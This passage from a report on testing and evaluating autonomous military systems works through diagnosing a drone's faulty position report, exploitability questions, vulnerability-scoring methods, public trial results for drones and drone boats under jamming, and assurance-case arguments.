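| 18:44:32 | The drone sends the wrong position |
| 18:44:50 | The operator forwards it to the artillery unit |

The crew's note is more than five minutes late and names the wrong component as the cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) report in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a study of incidents with driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, that notes like this are common. People often write the report after the truck has stopped, so the time they give can be off by several minutes, but automated log analysis needs a time accurate to within seconds. Their method uses several AI agents to look for the last moment the truck was working normally and the first error, then builds a timeline around them.

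Seegers and colleagues also remove the reporter's theory from the incident description and give it to only one agent, so that it can't influence the others. In one incident, a single agent without this protection followed a misleading theory. In another, only the agent that had seen the theory found a fully correct explanation, so discarding it would also have been a mistake. A test team can do the same by having one analyst check the crew's theory while the others work from the symptoms alone.

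### Locating the fault

The team then checks each place where the fault could lie.

| Place | What could have gone wrong | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera missed the landmarks | The images are dim, but a person can make out the hedges |
| Interpretation | The software misread the images | It matched a ditch to a hedge on the map |
| Decision | The drone should have held back its report | It was 90 per cent confident of its position, above the limit for reporting |
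| Action | The drone didn't fly as commanded | Its path matches the commands |
| Link | The message changed on the way | The message received matches the one sent |
| Operator | The operator missed a visible error | The screen showed no warning |

The fault is in interpretation, and it caused the wrong report. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as a general difficulty, with small failures early in the processing chain showing up at later stages.

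The earliest anomaly in the log isn't always the cause either. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a source fault from an effect passed on from elsewhere, a reaction that compensates for another problem, and an unrelated anomaly. In one of their cases, a self-driving car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because of a false prediction that the vehicle would get in the way. The planning software's caution looked like the fault, but it was a sensible response to that prediction.

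The automated method identified the faulty module in eight of nine real software faults. Without the step that reconstructs the traffic scene, and with only numerical records and rule checks, it identified three. Nine cases is a small sample, and the failure never came more than five seconds after the fault. A drone that takes a wrong turn early in its search and fails ten minutes later would be harder to diagnose.

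Finding the faulty code also doesn't show why the system failed. The method of Seegers and colleagues found the right file in 10 of 12 incidents. But when two experts judged its three best explanations for each incident, one accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in only four. A test team should therefore have two people judge the diagnosis independently and record where they disagree.

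### Blaming the operator too early

Nothing on the screen gave the operator reason to doubt the wrong position. A hurried investigation might still conclude "operator failed to verify report", because the operator was the last person to handle it. The team can test that conclusion by showing the same screen to ten other trained users. If nine of them also forward the report, retraining the first operator will achieve little.

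Poor test design can make operators appear responsible for failures they didn't cause. Porter and colleagues complain that testers usually make little effort to control which operators take part in which trials. If the newest crew happened to fly most of the difficult missions, its record would look bad regardless of its skill.

Unclear procedures can have the same effect. The Department of Defense describes how specialists used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to examine an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. This method treats people and software as parts of one control system and looks for commands that are missing, unwanted, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, yet the specialists found 50 more safety-critical issues. In some cases, the procedure for handing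 control between the person and the software was ambiguous. An accident during such a handover could easily be recorded as human error.

### Reproducing the failure

The easiest way to reproduce the failure is to feed the recorded images back into the same version of the software. If the position jumps again, the team can change one part of the recording at a time, for example by brightening the images, and see which change makes the jump disappear. Porter and colleagues suggest using this method to work backwards through the stages of processing. But once a change makes the drone choose a different route, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would have seen, so the team needs a simulation or a new flight.

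A failure may come and go between flights that the test plan treats as identical, because a change in height or cloud too small for a person to notice can alter how the software reads a scene. If a drone fails 40 per cent of the time, there is a 22 per cent chance that three repeat flights all succeed, so being unable to reproduce a failure is a weak reason to close the case.

The successful flights are also worth examining, since a system can succeed despite a bad decision. If the drone's position error rose from 3 metres to 15 in the jammed missions that succeeded, it was close to failing in those too.

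### Isolating the trigger

The team uses Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, to calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce the earlier split of four failures in ten jammed missions and none in ten unjammed ones. If jamming made no difference, the four failures would be equally likely to fall on any four of the 20 missions. There are 4,845 ways to choose four missions from 20, and 210 of them contain only jammed missions, so the probability is 210/4,845, or 0.043. Including the equally extreme case in which all four failures fall on unjammed missions doubles this to a two-sided *p* of 0.087.

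That is suggestive but weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the team picked out jamming only after looking through many conditions. With eight unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one would show a split this extreme by luck is roughly even.

If the team instead flies 20 missions of each kind and sees eight failures in the jammed ones and none in the others, *p* falls to 0.003. Chance is now a poor explanation. (This assumes that the team fixed the number of flights beforehand.)

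Even this result doesn't show that jamming alone is the cause. Suppose the jammer crew was available only in the evening, so the team flew all the jammed missions at dusk and all the others at noon. The two groups then differ in light as well as jamming, and the data can't separate the two possible causes. This problem is called confounding. More flights on the same timetable wouldn't fix it. If 200 jammed dusk missions produced 80 failures and 200 unjammed noon missions produced none, *p* would be tiny, but the cause would be just as uncertain.

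The team needs the two missing combinations. If it flies 20 missions of each, the possible causes predict different results:

| Cause | Failures when jammed at noon | Failures when unjammed at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming alone | About 8 | About 0 |
| Dusk alone | About 0 | About 8 |
| Either one | About 8 | About 8 |
| Both together | About 0 | About 0 |

The team should also repeat some flights of the original two kinds, in case anything has changed since, and fly all four kinds in random order.

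If the drone never fails in either of the missing combinations but still fails in about 40 per cent of jammed missions at dusk, the trigger is jamming and dusk together. That fits the diagnosis, because the drone doesn't need to match its camera view to the map when signals are clear, and it can tell a ditch from a hedge at noon.

### Five questions about the enemy

The team now knows when and why the drone fails. It can use the five questions below to judge whether an adversary could exploit the failure. The questions are this report's own synthesis, not an official method, and the answers are for the imaginary drone.

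| Could an enemy… | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| discover the trigger? | Probably | A red team with no inside information noticed it after watching six flights |
| create it? | Yes | Jamming is available on demand, and dusk comes every day |
| do so repeatedly? | Partly | Eight failures in 20 flights, so the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent |
| afford it? | Probably | One jammer is enough, but transmitting may give away its position |
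| cause mission failure by it? | Yes | The artillery fires at the wrong place unless another source corrects the position |

Whether an enemy will discover a weakness is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on the enemy's patience and access. Porter and colleagues propose measuring how many encounters with the system, how much time and what resources an opponent needs to work out its behaviour and develop a counter. Their example is OpenAI Five, an AI that played the video game Dota 2. It did well early in its first game against professionals, but by the end of that game the professionals had found a way to beat it consistently. However, video game players get quick, clear feedback, while an enemy on a battlefield may never learn why a drone reported the wrong field.

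Sending three drones might not help much, because drones with the same software are likely to fail together in the same evening light. If each drone failed independently 40 per cent of the time, all three would fail in only about 6 per cent of missions.

The enemy has to consider risk as well as money. A jammer that is cheap to buy becomes expensive if artillery destroys it each time it transmits. The enemy will also compare methods, and may ignore the map problem if putting a few branches over the vehicle works just as well.

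If the answer to any question is a firm "no", the weakness is not exploitable for now. An "unknown" shouldn't count as a "no", because it often means only that nobody has tried.

### Comparison with published scoring methods

Computer security teams have ranked weaknesses for years. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes three public methods relevant to the same questions. The last row of the table describes the mission-based risk assessment that US test teams use in planning.

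| Method | What it produces | Limits for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A severity score from 0 to 10, based on ease of attack and harm to data and services | Has no place for light, terrain or the whole mission |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days | Learns from past attacks, and a new drone has none |
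| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | A decision, from "track" to "act", based on known attacks, exposure and effect on the mission | Known attacks count heavily, so an unused weakness may look less urgent |
| Mission-based risk assessment | Attack scenarios with recommended remedies and tests | Starts from what its contributors expect, before the flights |

CVSS is the best-known severity score, and the way it is calculated shows why such scores can't replace the five questions. Version 3 usually adds a score for ease of attack, up to 3.9, to a score for impact, up to about 6. A flaw with an ease score of 0.8, the lowest in the sample of Hellsten and colleagues, and an impact score of 5.9 still gets 6.7 out of 10. The five questions would rule out a weakness that an enemy could not trigger, however much damage it could do.

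EPSS comes closer to predicting what attackers will do, but its estimates are based on attackers already observed. Hellsten and colleagues note that it gives very low scores to equipment in electricity substations, because criminals would struggle to make money from it. A hostile state has other motives. EPSS also estimates the chance of exploitation over only 30 days, while armed forces may keep a drone for many years. A 3 per cent chance over 30 days would grow to about 31 per cent over a year if that chance stayed constant.

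The methods also produce conflicting results. Hellsten and colleagues applied them to software flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. SSVC put 621 of 659 records in its lowest category and only two in its highest, and its rankings correlated weakly with those of the other methods. Hellsten and colleagues also summarise *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of 600 flaws in which only five ranked in the top 100 under all four methods tested.

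Hellsten and colleagues suggest two formulas for combining the scores, but they call both heuristic because the weights are a matter of judgement. Adding up the answers to the five questions would also involve a judgement about weights. Nobody has tested how well those questions predict what enemies do, so a total out of five would look more precise than it is. It is better to report the five answers separately, with the evidence for each.

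### Ranking the weaknesses

Four of the drone's problems, some of them from earlier examples, show how the ranking works.

| Problem | Effect without an enemy | Use to an enemy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose connector | One crash | None known | Inspect the other drones |
| Raindrops on the lens | Most missions fail in rain | Can wait for rain but not cause it | Repair for reliability |
| Jamming over open snow | 1.6 per cent of missions fail | 80 per cent fail when staged | Repair first where snow is common |
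| Jamming at dusk | Rare | About 40 per cent fail when staged | Repair first elsewhere |

A team that treated every failure as a vulnerability would rank all four together, probably with the raindrops first because they spoil the most missions. Some failures may come from the test rather than the system. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter that ignores a test rocket made to look like an anti-aircraft missile. The fighter may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly recognised that the rocket was harmless. Before ranking such a failure, the team has to check whether the real threat would also cause it.

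The opposite mistake is to dismiss a failure because it is rare. The Department of Defense suggests tracking failures over time, since recurring ones may point to exploitable weaknesses. Tracking is useful, but it could miss the snow problem, which seldom occurs until an enemy deliberately causes it.

### Fixing one trigger and leaving the cause

The developers could train the map-matching software on thousands of pictures taken at dusk. The drone might then pass every dusk test and still confuse ditches with hedges whenever the picture is dim, for example in smoke at noon. An enemy who can make smoke could then cause the failure in daylight.

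Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain this mistake precisely by separating conditions that are enough to reproduce a failure from changes that are enough to prevent it. In one of their simulations, a car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it.

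Jamming at dusk is enough to make the drone fail, and so is jamming in smoke. An enemy needs only one of these combinations, so the developers have to block both. They could make the map matching work in any dim picture or make the satellite receiver harder to jam. Either change would weaken both combinations. The team should also look for other conditions that produce the same fault, such as fog or a dirty lens, before it approves a repair.

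Porter and colleagues warn that more training data might not fix the problem and could disrupt behaviour that used to be reliable. They are especially sceptical of patching learned models against one attack at a time, because some other misleading input will nearly always exist. They would put more effort into detecting attacks and recovering from them. For example, the drone could compare the position it gets from its camera with its speed and heading, and hold back its report when they disagree. That would prevent a strike on the wrong field, but an enemy could then use jamming and smoke to keep the drone silent. The mission would still fail, though less dangerously, and the team should go through the five questions again for the new behaviour.

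### Retesting the repaired drone

The first retest repeats the conditions that caused the failure. If the repaired drone succeeds in all 20 jammed missions at dusk, it has clearly improved on the eight failures in 20 before the repair, although its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 14 per cent. The team then tests the related triggers, such as smoke and fog.

The team then runs regression tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything that used to work. The Department of Defense recommends documenting the cause of each failure and the steps that reproduce it, and automating regression tests where possible so that developers can repeat them after every code change. For learned software, even a small repair can require a wide retest. In its manual on AI-enabled systems, the department says that training on the same data several times can produce different models.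 Compressing a model to fit another computer may also change its behaviour. The team therefore has to test the exact version that will fly, on the drone's own computer.

These tests are all flawed because the developers know what is in them. They needed the failed flights to find the fault, and they will have adjusted the software until it handled those flights. Good results on these tests may show only that the drone can now handle one valley.

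The independent test dataset that the Department of Defense requires is useful here. Testers choose it with a trusted agent, who is appointed to help build and maintain the test data, and it should grow over time. Developers and testers also share a separate test set so both can measure the model in the same way. For flight tests, Porter and colleagues propose keeping developers from collecting training data at the test sites and from knowing the exact measures that will decide the result.

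Suppose the repaired drone fails once in 20 jammed dusk missions over the old valley and eight times in 20 over a new one. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.02), so the repair probably depends on something particular to the old valley. The developers should get the recordings from the new valley because they need them to diagnose the fault. But once they have them, the new valley no longer provides an independent test, so the next retest needs another valley.

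The red team should also return, with permission to change its methods. Porter and colleagues recommend checking whether attacks developed against an old version of a model still work on the new one. If they do, an enemy that captured a drone before the repair could still use what it learned from that drone.

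## What tests and exercises have found

The imaginary drone had full logs and a known number of flights. Public accounts of real tests rarely include either, so they leave some questions about what an enemy could do unanswered. The table lists exploitation as shown only if people playing the enemy made a mission fail and the published evidence rules out other causes. None of the six cases clearly meets that standard, though two come close.

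| Case | Main finding | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Army exercise at Fort Irwin, 2026 | Heat, wind and hills disrupted drones and links | Plausible for jamming |
| Attack drones in Alaska, 2025 | Drones crashed or missed under jamming | Close to shown for one drone |
| Navy drone boats off California, 2025 | Boats stalled and collided | Not tested |
| Navy mine-hunting equipment, fiscal 2025 | Too little data to judge | Not known |
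| Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter | "Not cyber survivable" | Close to shown, but without details |
| Remote minehunting vehicle, 2010s | Easy tests inflated its reliability | Not tested |

### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The most important was Next Generation Command and Control, a network of radios, satellite links, data stores and applications that the US 4th Infantry Division used to run its battle. The division fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, Fort Irwin's resident enemy force, which could choose its own moves. The regiment played China's army, according to Sky News Arabia's summary of a Wall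 Street Journal report.

*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a simulation team generated neighbouring divisions and extra enemy units, whose messages loaded the network with a realistic volume of traffic. The team was still working on ways to simulate jammed and intermittent links, so live jammers and the terrain had to supply most of the interference.

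Heat caused the most widely reported trouble. The air temperature approached 43°C in the Journal's account, while Hürriyet Daily News cites a peak of 50.5°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge, according to Minval Politika, which summarised the same Journal report in Russian. An Anduril drone had to land early. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reported that some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data until soldiers draped them with wet T-shirts. But DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes a water-cooled drone, the Perimeter 8, that worked by day and by night, so designers can evidently reduce the effects of heat.

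Wind and ridges also cut radio links. When scouts lost contact with their Neros Archer, a small drone flown through video goggles, they sometimes carried its antenna up a hill to reconnect. One scout admitted this "might not be the smartest thing", apparently because it could give away their position.

The opposing regiment jammed the drones as well. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that their video was "wonky" until they flew the drones above the jammers' reach. A larger drone, the Shadow, kept its connection during another attempt to disrupt its frequencies, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

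### Problems an enemy could cause, and problems it could only use

| Problem | Could an enemy cause it? | Could an enemy use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | No | Yes, by moving in the hottest hours |
| Strong wind | No | Yes, by waiting for it |
| Links lost behind ridges | No | Yes, by staying behind them |
| Jammed video | Yes | Yes, if flying higher fails or creates a new problem |

The systems proved vulnerable to heat, wind and ridges. Public accounts don't report whether the opposing regiment timed its moves to exploit these conditions.

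Jamming is different because the enemy controls it. At Fort Irwin it degraded the drone's video, but soldiers remedied this by flying higher, and no account connects the jamming to a failed mission. Flying higher could make the drone easier to see and shoot down. Testers could check by flying jammed and unjammed missions at both heights and counting how often the enemy spots the drone.

Other findings have several possible causes. Anduril lists the range of its Bolt-M attack drone at more than 12 miles (19 kilometres), but one operator had flown it less than half that distance. This doesn't show that the drone falls short of its advertised range, because the soldiers shared their airspace with other aircraft and had only short periods in which to launch, so they chose to make more, shorter flights. They also cut flights short to save batteries and avoid losing drones, according to Minval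 Politika. Attributing the short distances to jamming, or even to heat, would be a guess.

Soldiers' inexperience also makes it harder to identify the causes of problems. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without contractors' help, which is more realistic. But many soldiers were still learning to use the equipment, and Teledyne FLIR, which makes another of the drones, complained of having very little time to train them. Sky News Arabia reports that a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to get airborne, after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of that size in under a minute, a difference that may be due partly to practice and partly to the drone itself.

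Army evaluators collected the evidence needed to separate these causes. They paired soldiers' complaints with digital logs and used reports of faulty applications to find the corresponding network data. In August they had no results to share. Army leaders had already called the exercise a success on the day it ended, while acknowledging that some equipment might not go forward. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) notes that they did not name the equipment. In the U.S. Army's own account, *Army leaders*, the division's commander described the network as "functional but not optimized."

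The exercise tested autonomy only lightly. Some drones could track targets or return by themselves after losing their link, but soldiers generally had to identify targets on the video and decide whether to strike. A weakness in automatic target recognition could easily have gone unnoticed because the soldiers were identifying targets themselves. None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to the new network.

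Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that network monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. Investigators then had to determine whether someone had compromised it. The public evidence doesn't establish whether testers had encountered a cyberattack. The defence worked if the application was compromised, but if it was harmless, the unit lost a useful program to a false alarm, and testers should check whether an enemy could cause such alarms on purpose.

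The drones also helped the troops, which a report on failures alone would leave out. One scout platoon had lost two armoured vehicles and had one left, along with a handful of soldiers on foot. From cover, they used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles. According to Sky News Arabia, military officials also credited data-sharing tools with cutting mission planning and briefing time by two-thirds. A drone that overheats after a short flight may already have completed its mission, and testers would need to count completed missions to know how often this happens.

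### Attack drones under jamming in Alaska

The Artemis trials a year earlier came much closer to testing an exploitable weakness. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, ran the project to find cheap, long-range attack drones. DIU's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025) describes the project's purpose as operational testing where electronic warfare disrupts signals and satellite navigation is unavailable.

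For four days in June 2025, two of the four chosen companies, AeroVironment and Dragoon, flew prototype drones near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. Each drone had to find and crash into a target it had been trained to recognise. Soldiers from the Army's 11th Airborne Division tried to stop the drones with jammers, including six on a mountaintop.

AeroVironment's first drone failed to launch. Another crashed into a mountain after soldiers blocked its navigation, narrowly missing some of them. Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that the company hit a target using GPS but never hit one once GPS was blocked. Dragoon had engine trouble and then navigation problems. One of its drones flew past the target, hit the ground and burned. On the last day, another identified and hit the wrong armoured personnel carrier.

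AeroVironment's results are the strongest public evidence in these cases that an enemy could make an autonomous system fail. The soldiers had a way to trigger the failure, the drone's navigation got worse and the mission failed. But Trent Emeneker, who leads several autonomy projects at the DIU, told Defense News (2025) that it was too early to say why the drones had underperformed. Jamming and software bugs can interact, and nobody had yet analysed the data.

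The number of attempts also matters, and the reports don't give it. Suppose AeroVironment had flown three missions with GPS and three without, and hit the target once. Even if GPS made no difference, the hit would have come on a GPS mission half the time. Three hits with GPS and none without would be much better evidence that GPS mattered, because chance would produce that split only one time in twenty.

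Both sides also changed during the trial. The DIU wanted companies to learn from each day's failures and return with something better. The soldiers were learning too. According to C4ISRNET (2025), much of their equipment was more than 20 years old and had little effect on the first day. They were doing better by the end of the second day, partly because the trial had shifted from jamming the drones' control links to jamming satellite navigation. Dragoon's hit on the last day could reflect better software, luck or a gap in the jamming. To separate these explanations, the DIU would have had to fly the first day's software again under the last day's jamming.

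Officials counted Dragoon's hit as a success even though the drone chose the wrong vehicle. That is reasonable for a test of whether a prototype can recognise a vehicle and dive onto it, but as a mission it failed because the intended target survived. An adversary might also be able to exploit this kind of error, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle might also attack a decoy. The reports don't describe any test with decoys, so this is plausible but untested.

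The Alaska trial was also closer to developmental testing than its official purpose suggests. The manufacturers launched the drones themselves, and most of the five companies at the wider event had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. The poor results are therefore evidence about early prototypes, not a failure rate for finished weapons. It is still better to find such problems in a trial than after a large purchase.

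One of the other companies, Neros, was there to test a radio. Its Archer drone hovered about three metres above the soldiers while they tried to jam it, and its radio changed frequency each time. Soldiers at Fort Irwin later struggled to control the same model over ridges and among competing signals. Resisting old jammers at close range is little evidence of how well a drone will hold its link over a hill several kilometres away.

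### Jamming in Ukraine

Experience in Ukraine supports the general finding from Alaska. Chris Bonzagni, a consultant who helped run the trial, told Stockman that many of the American drones first delivered to Ukraine failed in combat because they were outdated or easy for the Russians to jam. The jammers used in Alaska were mostly older than those the drones would have faced in Ukraine, so the danger from a modern enemy is probably greater than the trial showed.

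A later Artemis result shows that a drone of this kind can keep working after it loses GPS. Auterion (2025), an American software company working with an unnamed Ukrainian manufacturer, announced in October that government evaluators had approved its drone after flight tests in Ukraine. The tests included navigation without GPS, long-distance flight and the final attack on a target. The drone navigates visually when satellite signals fail.

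This is a company's account of its own product, and it omits both the number of flights and the share that hit their targets. The flights in Ukraine may also have taken place beyond the reach of Russian jammers. Still, if the evaluators saw the drone attack successfully without GPS, then the concept can work and the failures in Alaska came from the particular prototypes. A buyer would then have reason to seek better software or a different supplier rather than abandon the project.

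Combat doesn't expose every weakness either. Anduril's Ghost X drone reached the front in Ukraine in December 2023, and Reuters quotes a claim that its service there "proved that the lessons learned earlier in the year were addressed". Yet a video from January 2025 shows a Ghost drone spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The crash shows that a type of drone already used in combat can still have faults unrelated to the enemy, though one crash can't show how often the drone fails.

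### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous boats off the California coast to showcase the best ones. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea Technologies, maker of the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built one of the boats, and Saronic, maker of the Corsair, built the other. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water and rescued.

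Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and a person with direct knowledge of both incidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. The DIU later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, but the pause doesn't show that the company's software caused either accident.

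Another group of boats had stopped unexpectedly in May, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post critical of Anduril that quotes the Wall Street Journal. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four of its sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report.

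These failures show why testers score whole missions. In April 2025 the Navy unit that buys drone boats praised a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward". By July at least one boat had stalled in a larger test with other boats around it. If the anonymous account is right, part of the problem was the connection between two suppliers' products, each of which could have passed its own tests.

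None of the accounts mentions a simulated enemy, so the trials did not test exploitation. An enemy could plausibly exploit the idling seen in some of the boats. Stopping is a sensible response to commands that a boat can't accept, just as the imaginary drone flies home when it loses radio contact. A red team would need to find out whether anything outside the boats' own network could make them reject their commands. If so, an enemy might stop a whole group at once, because the boats run the same software. If the cause was a faulty setting that only the crew could enter, the Navy has a reliability problem that an enemy can't exploit.

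### The same boats at war

Both kinds of boat later served in the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2026 that GARCs had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol, according to Jeans in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*. That averages about five knots, while the manufacturer advertises 22. Slow patrols are useful and provide some evidence that the boats are reliable, but little evidence of how they behave at high speed in a group, which is closer to the conditions of the collision. A source told Jeans that one GARC had recently become inoperable during another failed test in the Middle East.

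Stars and Stripes (2026), citing US Central Command, reported that three Corsairs attacked the naval base at Bandar Abbas on 12 July and struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility. A Corsair had helped rescue the crew of a downed Apache helicopter the month before. Five days after the strike, a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The target, the hulk of a retired assault ship off Hawaii, couldn't jam the GARC or shoot back.

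The Bandar Abbas strike is better evidence than any exercise that a Corsair can do its job in at least one real attack, but it is weak evidence of how often a Corsair would succeed. Even if all three boats reached their target, three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The strike also can't show whether the boats would resist jamming unless someone knows what the defenders tried. A red team can report this after a test, but an attacker in a war may have to guess.

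### Mines, missing data and an uncrewed helicopter

DOT&E's findings on uncrewed systems are more systematic than press accounts, but some of the most important are about tests that never took place. The US Navy hunts mines with equipment carried on its Independence-class littoral combat ships, including an uncrewed boat. DOT&E reported that the Navy did no operational testing of the ships with this equipment in fiscal 2025. DOT&E could not determine whether the equipment was effective because it had too little data on two of the systems, one that detects mines and one that destroys them. The Navy had put both into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual initial operational test.

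The Navy supplied data from its current use of the two systems, but DOT&E found the data insufficient. Data from ordinary service often don't show how much a system missed. A ship that finds eight mines in a strait may have found all of them or only a small fraction. If testers first lay 20 dummy mines and the ship finds eight, they know that it found 40 per cent.

By March 2026, the ships had replaced older minesweepers based in Bahrain (Military Times, 2026), and the war with Iran had begun. Commanders had to plan around equipment without test results showing how well it worked.

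Evidence on cyberattack was also incomplete. Because the test boat was unavailable, the Navy postponed a planned evaluation that would have included the uncrewed boat and its mine-hunting equipment. DOT&E accepted data from a Navy red team's cybersecurity testing. The public doesn't have the results of that testing, so it can't judge whether an adversary could exploit the system.

An earlier DOT&E report reached a firmer conclusion about the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective* quotes the finding that it was also "not operationally suitable, and not cyber survivable". The last part suggests an exploitable weakness, but the quote leaves out what access an attacker would need, how long the attack would take and whether a crew could recover. Those details would help the Navy decide what to repair first, but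 would also help an enemy. The Navy set up a team to work on the deficiencies.

### An older minehunter that passed easy tests

Unrealistic tests can make a system look better than it is. In the 2010s the Navy was developing the remote minehunting system, an uncrewed vehicle that would hunt mines for the same class of warship. Defense Daily's *Testing Of Littoral Ship's Mine Hunting System Unrealistic, Pentagon Office Says* reports that DOT&E found that testing by the Navy and its contractor had been unrealistic and had artificially inflated the system's reliability.

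This can happen without anyone falsifying a record. Suppose a vehicle runs for 300 hours and breaks down six times, an average of 50 hours between failures. At that rate, it would complete a 12-hour mission without a breakdown about 79 per cent of the time. Now suppose it spent 200 of those hours cruising in calm water, and all six failures came during the 100 hours it spent hunting for mines. The average while hunting is then less than 17 hours, and the chance of completing a 12-hour hunt falls to about 49 per cent.

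Both averages are arithmetically correct, but only the second reflects the job the Navy bought the vehicle to do. Using the 450 hours that GARCs spent on patrol to predict their reliability in a fast attack could create the same problem.

The minehunter's reliability problem would help an enemy, because frequent breakdowns make clearing a minefield take longer. But it was not necessarily a weakness an enemy could exploit, since the enemy can't choose when the vehicle breaks down. A test with realistic missions would have given the Navy a better estimate of the delay. The Navy would have needed a separate test to find out whether an enemy could cause breakdowns.

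### Which findings reach the public

Most of the published failures are ones that bystanders could see or soldiers experienced themselves, such as a drone hitting a hillside or a soldier having to carry 11 batteries up a mountain. Bystanders can't see an altered file or a poisoned training set, and the people who find one usually have to keep it secret. DARPA's SABER programme has published no results.

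This secrecy can make exploitable weaknesses look much rarer than they are. Suppose a set of tests finds 20 weaknesses, of which 12 are environmental and eight are exploitable. If half of the environmental ones become public but only one of the exploitable ones does, readers will learn of seven weaknesses, of which 14 per cent are exploitable, when the true share is 40 per cent. The press coverage of Fort Irwin, which described wet T-shirts and overheated servers, may have this bias, though nobody outside the Army can measure it.

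Restrictions on test reports keep faults and gaps in test data from the public, as well as attack methods. Inside Defense found that problems with the Navy's uncrewed mine-sweeping system appeared in the "controlled unclassified" version of an earlier DOT&E annual report but not in the public one. The system and its launch and recovery equipment had faults during testing, and the Navy had failed to collect a substantial amount of performance data. Some public reports have also become harder to find since DOT&E removed links to 25 years of its annual reports in July 2026, though the watchdog group POGO has archived the reports.

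The published record is also biased in both directions. Companies announce tests that went well, as Auterion did, while anonymous sources are more likely to call a reporter about a collision than about a boat's safe return. A total of published successes and failures would therefore not be useful. Individual cases are more informative, especially when they include a comparison, such as AeroVironment's flights with and without GPS. For that trial, even a count of the attempts in each condition would be more useful than another video of a crash.

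## How far a test result carries once the system is in use

A test records what one version of a system did on particular days against a particular opponent. A commander who receives a drone six months after its test wants to know what it will do next week, in different weather and against an enemy who has had that time to prepare. The test result helps only if the test conditions and the real ones are alike in the ways that affect what the drone does, and someone has to argue that they are.

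### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim about how a system will behave in use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three parts, which might look like this for the drone:

| Part | For the drone |
|---|---|
| Claim: what must be true for the system to be acceptable | In ordinary use, it reports a correct position in time in at least nine missions out of ten |
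| Evidence: what testers observed | 30 representative missions without a failure |
| Argument: why the evidence supports the claim | The drones in service run the tested software, do the same job over similar country, and face an enemy who acts like the one in the test |

Thirty straight successes are enough to support the claim, because they put the failure rate below 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The problem is usually in the third row. An office can have a clear claim and a long test report but never examine whether the report supports the claim, and this failure concerns Richard and colleagues most.

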